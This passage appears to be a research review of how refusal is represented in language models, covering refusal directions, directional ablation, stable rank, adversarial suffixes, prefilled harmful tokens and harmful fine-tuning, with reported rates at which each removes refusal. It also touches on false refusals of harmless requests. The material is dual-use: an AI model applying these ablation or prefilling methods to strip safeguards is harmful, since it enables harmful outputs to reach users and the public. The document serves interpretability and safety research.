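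When they trained directions to meet this condition, they found several that suppressed refusal far better than random directions did, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, they also removed the independent directions together. The success rate rose with each direction they added to the set and passed that of the single difference-in-means direction at four, with little gain after that. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no improvement. These results are good evidence that several mechanisms contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence that an attacker has to deal with each of them, since removing one difference-in-means direction worked better than removing three of the independent ones together.

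Gradient descent could find directions that the model never uses on real text. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes reduced its presence in the activations and got past refusal 36% of the time. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a suffix reduced the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to about its level on harmless prompts. However, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions on the same target answers, which they had produced with the help of the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

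### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that ask for something beyond their abilities, or that treat them as a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimates a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy were more alike than directions for missing information or missing abilities.

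They then added each direction in turn while the model answered 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. In Gemma, all eleven directions raised refusal to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on harmless ones. Most results for the other two models were similar, although the direction for incomplete requests was much weaker there. Every effective direction thus gave nearly the same trade-off, raising refusal of harmless requests about as much as refusal of harmful ones. Rates this close to 100% could hide differences between directions, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. The directions did change how the model refused. Some produced moral judgments, and others short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model is not human.

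Removal gave a different picture. The table shows the share of refused prompts that each model stopped refusing after the ablation of one direction.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from one kind of refusal (range over eleven) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| Estimated from a mixture of all eleven | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Simple geometry can explain why adding works for nearly every direction and ablating for so few. Suppose one direction controls refusal and an estimate has cosine similarity c with it. Adding the estimate still pushes activations along the controlling direction, but less efficiently, and doubling the strength compensates when c = 0.5. Ablation has no adjustable strength, and it leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the controlling component in place, which is 75% at c = 0.5. A direction estimated from all eleven kinds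 is probably closer to what they share.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features. They found a core of features that recurred across the kinds of refusal, which is evidence for a shared part, and other features specific to a style or subject. Their ablation results are not fully consistent, however. They report that removing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals and left 30% to 50% of several other kinds, but removing it in the pooled test eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals.

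Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ask how many dimensions it takes to control refusal. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably induces a behaviour when added and suppresses it when ablated. Each dimension up to that number should improve control, and any beyond it should help little or not at all. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and counted an intervention as successful only if the answer stayed coherent.

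Refusal of harmful requests needed one dimension in both Qwen and Llama. Several different directions worked, which agrees with the finding of cones. Wang and colleagues built their subspaces by clustering, singular value decomposition and principal component analysis. All three methods worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed to give effective control in Llama. This is probably because it first subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which is the difference-in-means vector.

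Wang and colleagues also studied general refusal, where the model declines harmless questions because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. Ablating even five dimensions failed in all four test settings in Llama, and in Qwen it changed refusal but also made the answers incoherent. General refusal could still have five or fewer dimensions, because they estimated these subspaces from activations at the end of finished refusals and answers, which may not be the positions that determine whether the model refuses. Ablating the subspace for harmful requests also had little effect on general refusal, so the two kinds of refusal seem to depend on different parts of the activations.

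By contrast, telling the ablated models to refuse harmful requests did not restore refusal in either one. In this they were more like the edited Qwen models of 2024 than like Llama 2.

### Three counts and the stable rank

These studies count how many directions represent refusal, how many can each control it, and how many someone must remove to suppress it. In the invented model that refuses when a sum exceeds 1.5, one direction represents refusal, any direction in a cone can control it, and removing one is enough to suppress it. The earlier invented model with separate coordinates for fraud, weapons and malware needs three directions to represent refusal. Adding any of the three induces refusal, but removing one suppresses it only for that direction's topic, so someone would have to remove all three to suppress it entirely.

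How well a model resists ablation depends only on how many directions an attacker must remove. If safety training widened the cone without raising this number, an attacker would have more directions to choose from but no more to remove. Similarly, training a model to refuse in eleven styles could add directions that represent refusal while all eleven styles still depended on one shared direction.

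The stable rank measures how many directions represent refusal. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 10, 3 and 1 give a stable rank of (100 + 9 + 1) / 100 = 1.10, so one direction dominates. Three equal values give 3, whatever their size. The ordinary rank is 3 in both cases. Unlike the ordinary rank, the stable rank hardly changes when noise adds many tiny singular values.

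A low stable rank doesn't guarantee that ablating one direction will stop refusal. Suppose half of the harmful prompts produce (10, 3) and the other half (10, −3), harmless prompts produce (0, 0), and the model refuses if either coordinate has an absolute value of at least 1. The singular values are in the ratio 10 to 3, so the stable rank is 1.09. Ablating the difference-in-means direction removes the first coordinate but leaves 3 or −3 in the second, so the model still refuses every harmful prompt, even though the second direction carries only about 8% of the total squared size. If the stable rank rose during safety training, that would be a reason to expect more resistance to ablation, but an ablation test would still have to confirm it.

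### How many directions an attacker has to remove

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that remove different numbers of directions. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) compared removing one direction with removing sets of two to seven closely related ones in eight models. The table shows the share of 159 harmful requests that each model complied with after ablation. The middle column shows the results for the best single direction they found with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method.

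| Model | Difference-in-means direction | Best gradient direction | Two to seven directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with an added defence | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.8% |

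Removing several directions worked better than removing one in every model, but for different reasons. In Gemma 2 9B, a better single direction accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In Qwen 7B and Qwen 2.5 3B, removing one direction was already almost enough. The two Llama models look more like cases in which refusal survives the loss of any one direction. Even there the comparison is uneven, because Piras and colleagues searched many combinations for the best set but did no comparable search for the difference-in-means direction. The single-direction figure for Llama 2 7B also depends heavily on the estimate. Piras and colleagues got zero, while Arditi and colleagues got 22.6% with the same kind of edit, the same number of test requests from the same benchmark and the default system prompt.

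In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed one, three and five directions from models of different sizes. His method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations and takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. A response counted as a success if the model agreed to a harmful request and gave harmful information.

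| Model | Unedited | One, by difference in means | One, by Winninger's method | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction eliminated much of the refusal in the smaller Qwen 3 models, but little in the 8B and 14B models. Removing up to ten random directions from those two larger models had no effect, so the 8B model's gains in compliance did not come from general damage. In the 1.7B model, random removals raised compliance from 22% to 45%, so damage may explain part of its result. Removing the later directions without the first was much less effective. These results are consistent with one direction mattering most and others backing it up. They don't settle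 how many directions the 14B model uses, because removing five still left most of its refusal in place.

When Winninger added the second direction to harmless prompts in the 8B model, it induced some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense. The third, fourth and fifth directions had no clear effect. A direction can therefore help to sustain refusal without being able to produce it, and a test that requires both, like Wang and colleagues', could miss it. Winninger also found no clear relation between a direction's eigenvalue, which measures its importance to the classifier, and its effect on behaviour, so measures based only on the size of directions, including the stable rank, may not reflect their effect on behaviour.

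These comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training because the models differ in size, family and training method. Winninger also used other language models to judge the answers, and he warns that changing the judge's instructions can change the scores. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### When the estimate is at fault

An ablation can fail because refusal depends on more directions than the edit removed, or because the edit removed the wrong one. A direction estimated from harmful and harmless prompts also picks up any other differences between the two sets. If all the harmful prompts are about crime and the harmless ones are about cooking, the difference in means includes the difference between those topics. Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest that these unrelated differences matter, since their optimised directions reduced the loss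 on TruthfulQA by 40% on average compared with the difference in means.

*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found that matching the topics of harmful and harmless prompts produced directions that were much worse at removing refusal from Qwen 3.5 2B. Petrov compared, for example, harmful prompts about hacking with harmless ones about network security. The model still refused at least nine of ten test prompts when he used directions from these topic-matched prompts. With general harmless prompts as the baseline, the directions eliminated refusal on all ten when he edited any one of six layers.

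According to Petrov, matching cancels most of the difference between the two sets and leaves vectors too short to have an effect. That can't be right for directional ablation as defined above, which first scales the direction to length one. A short difference could still make the direction less accurate, because the same amount of sampling noise rotates a short vector more than a long one. Harmless prompts about hacking may also activate part of the refusal mechanism, so subtracting them would remove some of the signal. The evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Petrov found only a modest gap in how well the two kinds of direction captured the contrast between refused and answered prompts (60% against 69%), which seems too small to explain a complete failure.

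His study covers only one small model of unusual design and ten test prompts. Matching doesn't always fail, since Winninger also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar topics, and his directions worked well in the smaller Qwen 3 models. It is less clear whether they worked less well in his larger models because those models had more refusal directions or because matched pairs gave poorer estimates there. Several extraction methods gave the same result, that one direction was not enough. This makes a fault in any single method a less likely explanation, but the prompts could still be at fault.

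The endpoint of the edit can be wrong even when the direction is right. Ablation sets the component along r to zero, and zero need not be the normal level for prompts that the model answers. Suppose the component averages 12 on harmful prompts and 8 on harmless ones. Ablation moves it to 0, which is further from the harmless level than the harmful prompts were. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, propose replacing h with

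h − r(rᵀh) + r(rᵀν),

where ν is again the mean over harmless prompts. This sets the component to 8. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant is the harmless level.

Marshall and colleagues tested ten models with a version of this edit that makes the level of refusal adjustable. In one, a recurrent network from the RWKV family, plain ablation produced gibberish, while the corrected edit produced coherent answers to harmful requests. Both edits use the same single direction, so a breakdown under ablation does not show that a model's refusal is spread over several directions.

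These errors matter for any test of whether safety training spreads refusal. Further training can rotate the refusal direction as well as add new ones. If the direction found before the extra training has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the one the model uses afterwards, ablating the old direction leaves about half of the component along the new one. The model then looks more resistant, even though one direction still controls refusal. A fair comparison requires estimating the direction afresh in each version of the model, with the same prompts and the same amount of searching, before removing a second direction.

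## Why refusal training produces a concentrated signal

Refusals tend to start with similar words, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Labunets argues that this repetition helps explain why a single direction can control refusal. When many training examples share an opening, they push the model's activations in much the same direction, whatever the harmful requests were about.

### The push from one example

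Let h be the last-layer activation at the position where the answer begins. Each token k has an output vector wₖ, whose dot product with h, plus a constant, is the token's score, and pₖ is the resulting probability. If the refusal in a training example begins with token r, the loss on that token is −log pᵣ, and its gradient with respect to h is

g = Σ pₖwₖ − wᵣ.

Training works against the gradient, so the push on h is

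−g = wᵣ − Σ pₖwₖ.

It points towards the output vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently predicts.

Suppose there are only two tokens, "I" with output vector (1, 0) and "Sure" with (0, 1). On a fraud prompt, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 90%, and the training refusal begins with "I". The push is (1, 0) − (0.1, 0.9) = (0.9, −0.9). On a weapons prompt where "Sure" has 80%, the push is (0.8, −0.8), which points in the same direction. The subject of the request affects the push only through the probabilities the model assigns. If the second refusal began with "Sorry" instead, its push would involve a third output vector and point in a different direction. Once the model gives "I" 90%, the push shrinks to (0.1, −0.1), so training on a prompt the model already refuses in the expected words changes the model little.

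Labunets derives this only for supervised fine-tuning. For the first token in DPO, the same algebra gives a push proportional to wᵣ − wₛ, where s is the first token of the rejected answer, because the model's expectation terms cancel. Repeated openings would align the pushes in DPO too if the rejected answers also start alike.

### From openings to stable rank

For N examples, Labunets stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix

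G = (P − E)Wᵀ.

Row i of P holds the model's probabilities for prompt i, row i of E has a 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else, and the columns of W are the output vectors. He then proves that the stable rank of E is

N / c = 1 / f,

where c is the number of refusals with the commonest first token and f is their share of the total. The proof is short. No refusal has two first tokens, so the matrix EᵀE has the count of each token on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared singular values of E are therefore those counts. They add up to N, and the largest is c.

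| Openings of 80 refusals | Stable rank of E | With 160 refusals in the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| One shared opening | 80/80 = 1 | 160/160 = 1 |
| 60 with one opening, 20 with another | 80/60 = 1.33 | 160/120 = 1.33 |
| 60 with one opening, 20 all different | 80/60 = 1.33 | 160/120 = 1.33 |
| Sixteen groups of five | 80/5 = 16 | 160/10 = 16 |

Only the share of the most common opening matters, so adding rare openings has no effect if that share stays the same. Doubling the data in the same mix also leaves the stable rank of both G and E unchanged, because repeating every row of a matrix doubles all its squared singular values. It is a reasonable inference, though not one of Labunets's results, that more safety training alone would not cause this mechanism to spread refusal over more directions.

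The inference is safest for a single point in training. As training continues, examples with the most common opening may contribute less to the gradient once the model assigns that opening a high probability. Rarer openings could then account for more of the remaining gradient, even though the mix of data is the same. The lemma doesn't cover this effect because it describes only the training targets, not how the model changes during training.

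Varied openings may also raise the stable rank of the gradients much less than that of the targets. Suppose a model is certain to begin its answers to all 80 prompts with "Sure", and the target refusals fall into 16 equal groups, each with a different opening other than "Sure". E then has a stable rank of 16. But every row of P − E contains the same push away from "Sure", so the stable rank of P − E is only 160/85, or about 1.9. If the output vectors of two openings, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", are nearly parallel, multiplying by Wᵀ also brings the corresponding gradients closer together.

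### Tests on a trained model

Training changes the activations by changing the weights. If J holds the derivatives of h with respect to the weights, a small step with learning rate η moves h by roughly −ηJJᵀg, which may not point in the same direction as −g. Labunets therefore measured the change in activations directly in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct. For each example, he took one very small training step on that example alone, recorded how the activations changed, and restored the weights.

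He used seven sets of 60 prompts and three kinds of target: the model's own refusals, the answers it gave after ablation, and random English words. At layer 7, where ablation works well, a training step on refusals moved the average activation along the refusal direction, and a step on either of the other targets moved it the opposite way. This pattern held only partially at the last layer. The result for random words is consistent with the gradient formula, because the model already assigns a high probability to a refusal opening on these prompts, and training on any other target moves it away from that opening.

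Comparing only the averages ignores how the examples vary around them, so Labunets also compared the main directions of this variation in the measured changes with those in the harmful prompts' activations. At the last layer, the overlap was larger for refusals than for the other two targets in every dataset. At layer 7, where ablation matters most, the overlap was smaller and depended more on the dataset than on the target. The average movement at that layer is therefore good evidence that refusal training produces the direction, but the overlap in variation is not specific to refusal.

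With refusals as targets, the measured changes and the activations (with the harmless mean subtracted) had closely matching stable ranks at both layers, about 1 to 3 out of a possible 60 for 60 prompts. At layer 7, the leading direction of the changes had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in a stream of 2,048 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, 0.56 means that only about a third of the squared length of one direction lies along the other.

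All these steps started from a model that had finished safety training. They show that another refusal example would push along the existing direction, but they are weaker evidence of how that direction first formed.

To test the effect of openings, Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that the model had refused with an answer beginning with "I", and paired them with new refusals that used a pool of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the size of the pool. At the last layer it soon levelled off, which he attributes to the model's predictions staying the same, as in the example with "Sure". As the gradients were propagated back to layer 7, their stable rank grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 in all nine settings. The ratio of the stable rank at layer 7 to that of the targets varied much more, from 0.5 to 1.9, so the lemma predicts the direction of the effect better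 than its size.

Labunets also derived a bound on how much the stable rank can change between layers. It assumes that going back one layer multiplies every example's gradient by the same invertible matrix. The stable rank can then grow or shrink by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the matrix's condition number (the most it stretches any vector divided by the least). Over several layers, this bound becomes too loose to use. With κ = 2 at each of the eight steps from layer 15 to layer 7, it allows a 65,536-fold change, while the stable rank for 80 prompts can only lie between 1 and 80.

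The assumption is also false for real transformers, where the matrix depends on the prompt. Labunets fitted the best shared matrix he could, using the 20 main directions of the last-layer gradients. Even on the examples he had fitted it to, the matrix left about 35% of the squared size of the layer-7 gradients unexplained, and its estimate of the change in stable rank was off by 34%. Its condition number was 15.4, which would allow a change by a factor of more than 200. The theory therefore allows the doubling observed in this model but does not predict it.

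In another test he varied the prompts. He formed nine sets of 80 prompts that the model refused. The dataset pairs each prompt with a refusal, and the number of different openings among these refusals ranged from 1 to 16 across the sets. For sets with more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction produced a smaller rise in harmful answers and a slightly smaller refusal delta. But the weights were the same throughout, so the test shows which prompts are harder to attack, not what training on them would do. The model's own refusals were also much less varied than the dataset's, so the results may reflect some other difference between the sets, such as a wider range of subjects in those with more openings.

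For these sets, the stable rank of the raw gradients grew by a factor of 2.2 on average from the last layer to layer 7, while that of the measured activation changes shrank slightly, to 0.83 times its last-layer value.

The derivation and these tests cover only the first token of the refusal. They also treat each example separately, whereas real training combines many examples and carries momentum from one step to the next. Labunets studied only one small model family, in English.

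### A small change to the weights

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier account that starts from the weights. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with a text. The combination determines whether an input is unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". They first taught the models the tasks, then gave them safety training by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning, which directly lowers the probability of harmful answers. Every refusal was the same "null" token.

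They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones in the first MLP matrix of each of the last two layers. The outputs of the difference, ΔW, lay mostly along directions that the old matrix W hardly used, and they were large for unsafe inputs but small for safe ones. Suppose W turns every input into a vector (a, 0). Safety training adds a ΔW that turns unsafe inputs into (0, b) and safe ones into (0, 0). The new matrix still gives (a, 0) for safe inputs but gives (a, b) for unsafe ones, and later layers can use b as a signal to refuse. If real models work this way, that would explain why ablation can remove refusal with little loss of general ability, since deleting the second coordinate restores what the model computed before.

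The signal was also concentrated. As safety training progressed, the activations on unsafe inputs stretched mainly along one direction, which came to account for nearly 62% of their variance, compared with 12% for safe inputs. After subtracting each group's mean, these shares correspond to stable ranks of about 1.6 for unsafe inputs and 8.3 for safe inputs.

On Jain and colleagues' account, more safety training should concentrate refusal further, or at least strengthen it without spreading it. In their experiments, stronger training, by DPO or with a higher learning rate, separated safe from unsafe inputs more widely and made the few directions of ΔW more prominent. Multiplying ΔW by a factor greater than one, without further training, made a model with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks and kept its performance on safe inputs. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't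 change its stable rank, so a model can refuse jailbreak prompts more reliably while ΔW remains just as concentrated. One type of disguised request still succeeded 97.2% of the time against a DPO model, because its activations resembled those of safe inputs and ΔW had little effect on them.

The synthetic data may have produced part of this concentration. Every refusal used the same null token, so the targets have a stable rank of exactly 1 by Labunets's lemma, and the experiment can't show whether more varied refusals would have had the same effect. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters and weight changes in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. For these models, they compared the pretrained versions with the chat versions, which differ by general instruction training as well as safety training.

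Later work better supports the idea that the change is concentrated than that it is specific to safety. *LoX* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the leading directions of the alignment update. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful training overlapped with those directions no more than mathematics training did. They looked at where later weight changes fall, while Jain and colleagues looked at which inputs activate the safety change, so both results could be right. A matrix might respond mainly to unsafe prompts and still write along directions that other training also uses.

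Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the effect of the amount of safety training in *Safety at One Shot*. They fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten passes on one refusal, chosen from 256 candidates. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers.

| Model | Before | After harmful training | After one refusal example |
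|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

They attribute this to the gradients on safety examples, which have a few dominant directions that point almost opposite to those of harmful training. If one refusal example supplies most of the useful direction, more examples of the same kind can add little. However, these models had all learned to refuse before the harmful training, so a single example may have restored a mechanism that it could not have created from scratch.

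### The first few tokens

The signal can also be concentrated at particular token positions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over its first few output tokens. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Because these openings all start with "I", Labunets's lemma gives the first tokens a stable rank of at most 1.04 in both models.

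Even a model without safety training rarely gives harmful answers when it is made to begin with a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For pretrained Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned how to continue such a sentence during pretraining, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening.

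Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to each aligned model and its pretrained version, and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Changing only the first few tokens' probabilities can make a model look safe. For example, if training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the whole answer has a probability of zero, even if the model would still complete it with certainty once given that token.

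Llama 2 7B chat gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests when its reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when it began with 40. Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example refusals don't start them with part of a harmful answer, and reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful beginning that it could learn to recover from.

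Qi and colleagues also tested the account by changing how the model was fine-tuned. Training Llama 2 7B chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the largest gradients came from the first few tokens. They then added a penalty that kept the model's probabilities for the first five tokens close to their original values and only weakly constrained the later ones. After full training on harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. Preserving what the model does at the start of an answer seems to protect refusal better than freezing weights, which did little in Wei and colleagues' experiments. However, an attacker who controls the training can omit the penalty.

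*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains the pattern with gradients. After "I cannot", the pretrained model already assigns high probability to most of what follows, so the later tokens produce only small gradients. The gradient shrinks for the same reason as in the example with "I" and "Sure", but along the answer instead of over the course of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients, partly because they influence every later prediction.

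Lyu and colleagues also prove that supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later tokens nearly unchanged, but the theorem's conditions limit what it shows about more training. The number of training steps is fixed in advance, and doubling it halves the largest step size allowed. The theorem therefore limits how far training can move the model in total, and doesn't show that training stays shallow if it continues indefinitely. It also assumes that the model is almost certain of each later token, but in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5. The theorem limits a late token's gradient in proportion to √(2ε), where ε is the shortfall from certainty. At ε = 0.5 this factor is 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any reduction in the gradient.

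Their experiment is more informative about the amount of safety training than the theorem is. They trained Llama 2 7B chat further on the same harmful requests and refusals in three forms, mixed with ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then answered harmfully when its reply contained 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text, either at the start or partway through a refusal.

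| Further training | Start, 25 | Start, 100 | Inserted, 25 | Inserted, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after inserted harmful text | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on more plain refusals left the model easy to redirect, while the other two forms taught it to recover. This agrees with the first-few-tokens account, which predicts that more plain refusals strengthen the opening of a response and do little for the rest. However, the extra training used only 256 harmful requests, a small number for a model that had already had extensive safety training.

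Shallowness also varies with the training method. Standard DPO trains on harmful answers as well as refusals, and it suppresses later tokens somewhat. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a measure of this suppression averaged 3.3 over positions 20 to 100 after standard DPO, and 9.0 after a version that presented the training in stages. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. The divergence from the unaligned model then extends over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards, so it is still concentrated, but no longer in the first tokens.

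A model's activations may also distinguish harmful from harmless content later in an answer, even when the model does not refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of answers. Activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers grew longer, though activations at the answers' own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Safety training can therefore have shallow effects on output even when the information needed to refuse is available throughout the answer.

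Deeper refusal in this sense doesn't necessarily use more directions. Directional ablation acts at every token position, so a model that has learned to stop halfway through a harmful answer would still lose that ability if late refusal used the same direction as early refusal. Training on recovery would make ablation harder only if it taught the model a second way to refuse, and measurements of token probabilities can't show whether it has.

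## What happens when the same kind of training continues

No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of safety training, with everything else fixed, and then measured how many weights or directions refusal depends on. Studies that vary the amount tend to measure behaviour instead. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and measured false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request that looks dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of one set of such requests after training on full refusals, and 71% after training on the same refusals without the "I'm sorry" sentence. The paper reports the same trend with larger safety datasets, but these figures don't measure how the extra data changed the internal structure of refusal. A direct test would be to ablate a direction from the models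 trained on small and large datasets and compare how much refusal remains.

Without such a test, the evidence on the effect of more safety training comes from successive checkpoints of one model, single fine-tuning runs, and models trained on extra refusal examples while learning other tasks.

### Successive checkpoints of OLMo 2

Labunets compared five released versions of the 1B OLMo 2 model: the base model, the versions after SFT and after DPO, an intermediate version from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the final Instruct model. For each version, he used 60 harmful prompts to estimate a refusal direction at every layer, then ablated it and counted the remaining refusals.

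The base model refused little, and ablation changed almost nothing, though he notes that it could still contain a refusal mechanism that this estimate misses. The other four versions all refused nearly every prompt before ablation. The SFT version already had a working refusal direction, but ablation removed substantially more refusals from the three later versions, so they refused less often afterward than the SFT version did. In this family, refusal was easier to remove after more stages of training.

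The geometry hardly changed over the same stages. From the SFT version onwards, the directions were all close to the final model's direction, and the stable ranks largely overlapped across the layers. This fits the prediction that training settles the direction early, and there is no sign that refusal spread.

If the direction and the stable rank stayed the same, the increase in ablation's effectiveness may come from a change in how later layers respond to the activations. In the earlier invented model with activations of (10, 3) and (10, −3), the model still refused after ablation because the second coordinate was over its threshold of 1. If further training raised that threshold to 4, the activations and their stable rank would be unchanged, but the same ablation would stop the model from refusing. Labunets's measurements don't show whether anything like this happened in OLMo 2.

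They also don't show that a larger dose was responsible, because the checkpoints differ in data and objective too, as Labunets cautioned. Even the same training stage can affect different models differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. The versions refused at similar rates after SFT, but the same DPO recipe made their refusal rates diverge. The F statistic, which compares the differences between versions with the differences between repeated runs, rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 under DPO. The number of stages is therefore a poor measure of dose, even when the recipe for each stage is fixed.

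### Step by step within one run

The objective and data stay the same within a single training run. As part of an experiment on varied refusals, Labunets fine-tuned the OLMo 2 Instruct model, one example at a time, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals had 8 different openings in one run and 16 in another. He tracked the effect of ablation during training.

In both runs, the refusal delta peaked in a narrow window around the point where the refusal rate first reached its maximum, and then declined. The highest values were 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16, which would be 22 and 15 of the 40 questions. These results are the closest thing in the literature to a dose curve. Beyond a certain point, more steps on the same data made ablation less effective, which is the opposite of the result from the checkpoints.

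Spreading is only one possible reason. With 40 questions repeated many times, the model could have memorised a refusal for each one. These refusals would survive the removal of a shared direction but wouldn't protect against new questions. The model could also have started to refuse other harmless prompts, including those used to estimate the refusal direction. Much of the refusal signal would then cancel out of the difference in means, and ablation would remove the wrong direction. The delta can also shrink because the model refuses less before ablation. Labunets tracked refusal rates during training but not stable rank, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

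The model had also finished its safety training before either run began, so the curve shows how refusal extends to a new subject. The curve may look different when a model first learns to refuse harmful requests.

### Adding refusals while a model learns other tasks

Fine-tuning on harmless tasks often erodes refusal, and one remedy is to mix refusals into the new data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared models trained with and without this mixture in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples per task. In one condition, they added the same 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with answers to every task. In another, they used those 500 examples only for distillation, which penalises the model for departing from the original model's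 next-token scores.

The added refusals lowered the share of harmful requests that Mistral answered by an average of 51.1 points relative to the original model, and raised its refusal of harmless but dangerous-looking requests by 53.4 points. Distillation changed the two rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then estimated the refusal direction again in each fine-tuned model. In Mistral, distillation kept the direction closer to the original than the added refusals did, although the added refusals made the model refuse far more. In Llama, most refusals survived ablation of the new direction after training with the added refusals, so the result can't be explained by ablating an outdated direction. This is the best available sign that more refusal examples can make refusal harder to remove.

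The result could still come from a poor estimate of the refusal direction. They used layer 12 in Llama throughout, as Arditi and colleagues had for the original model, and a direction from another layer might have worked better after fine-tuning. A bigger worry is that their harmless prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests worded to resemble dangerous ones. A model trained on extra refusals starts to decline such requests, so some of the refusal signal would cancel out of the estimate, as in the chemistry runs. Removing a second direction, or using plainly harmless prompts, would show whether Llama had acquired another way to refuse.

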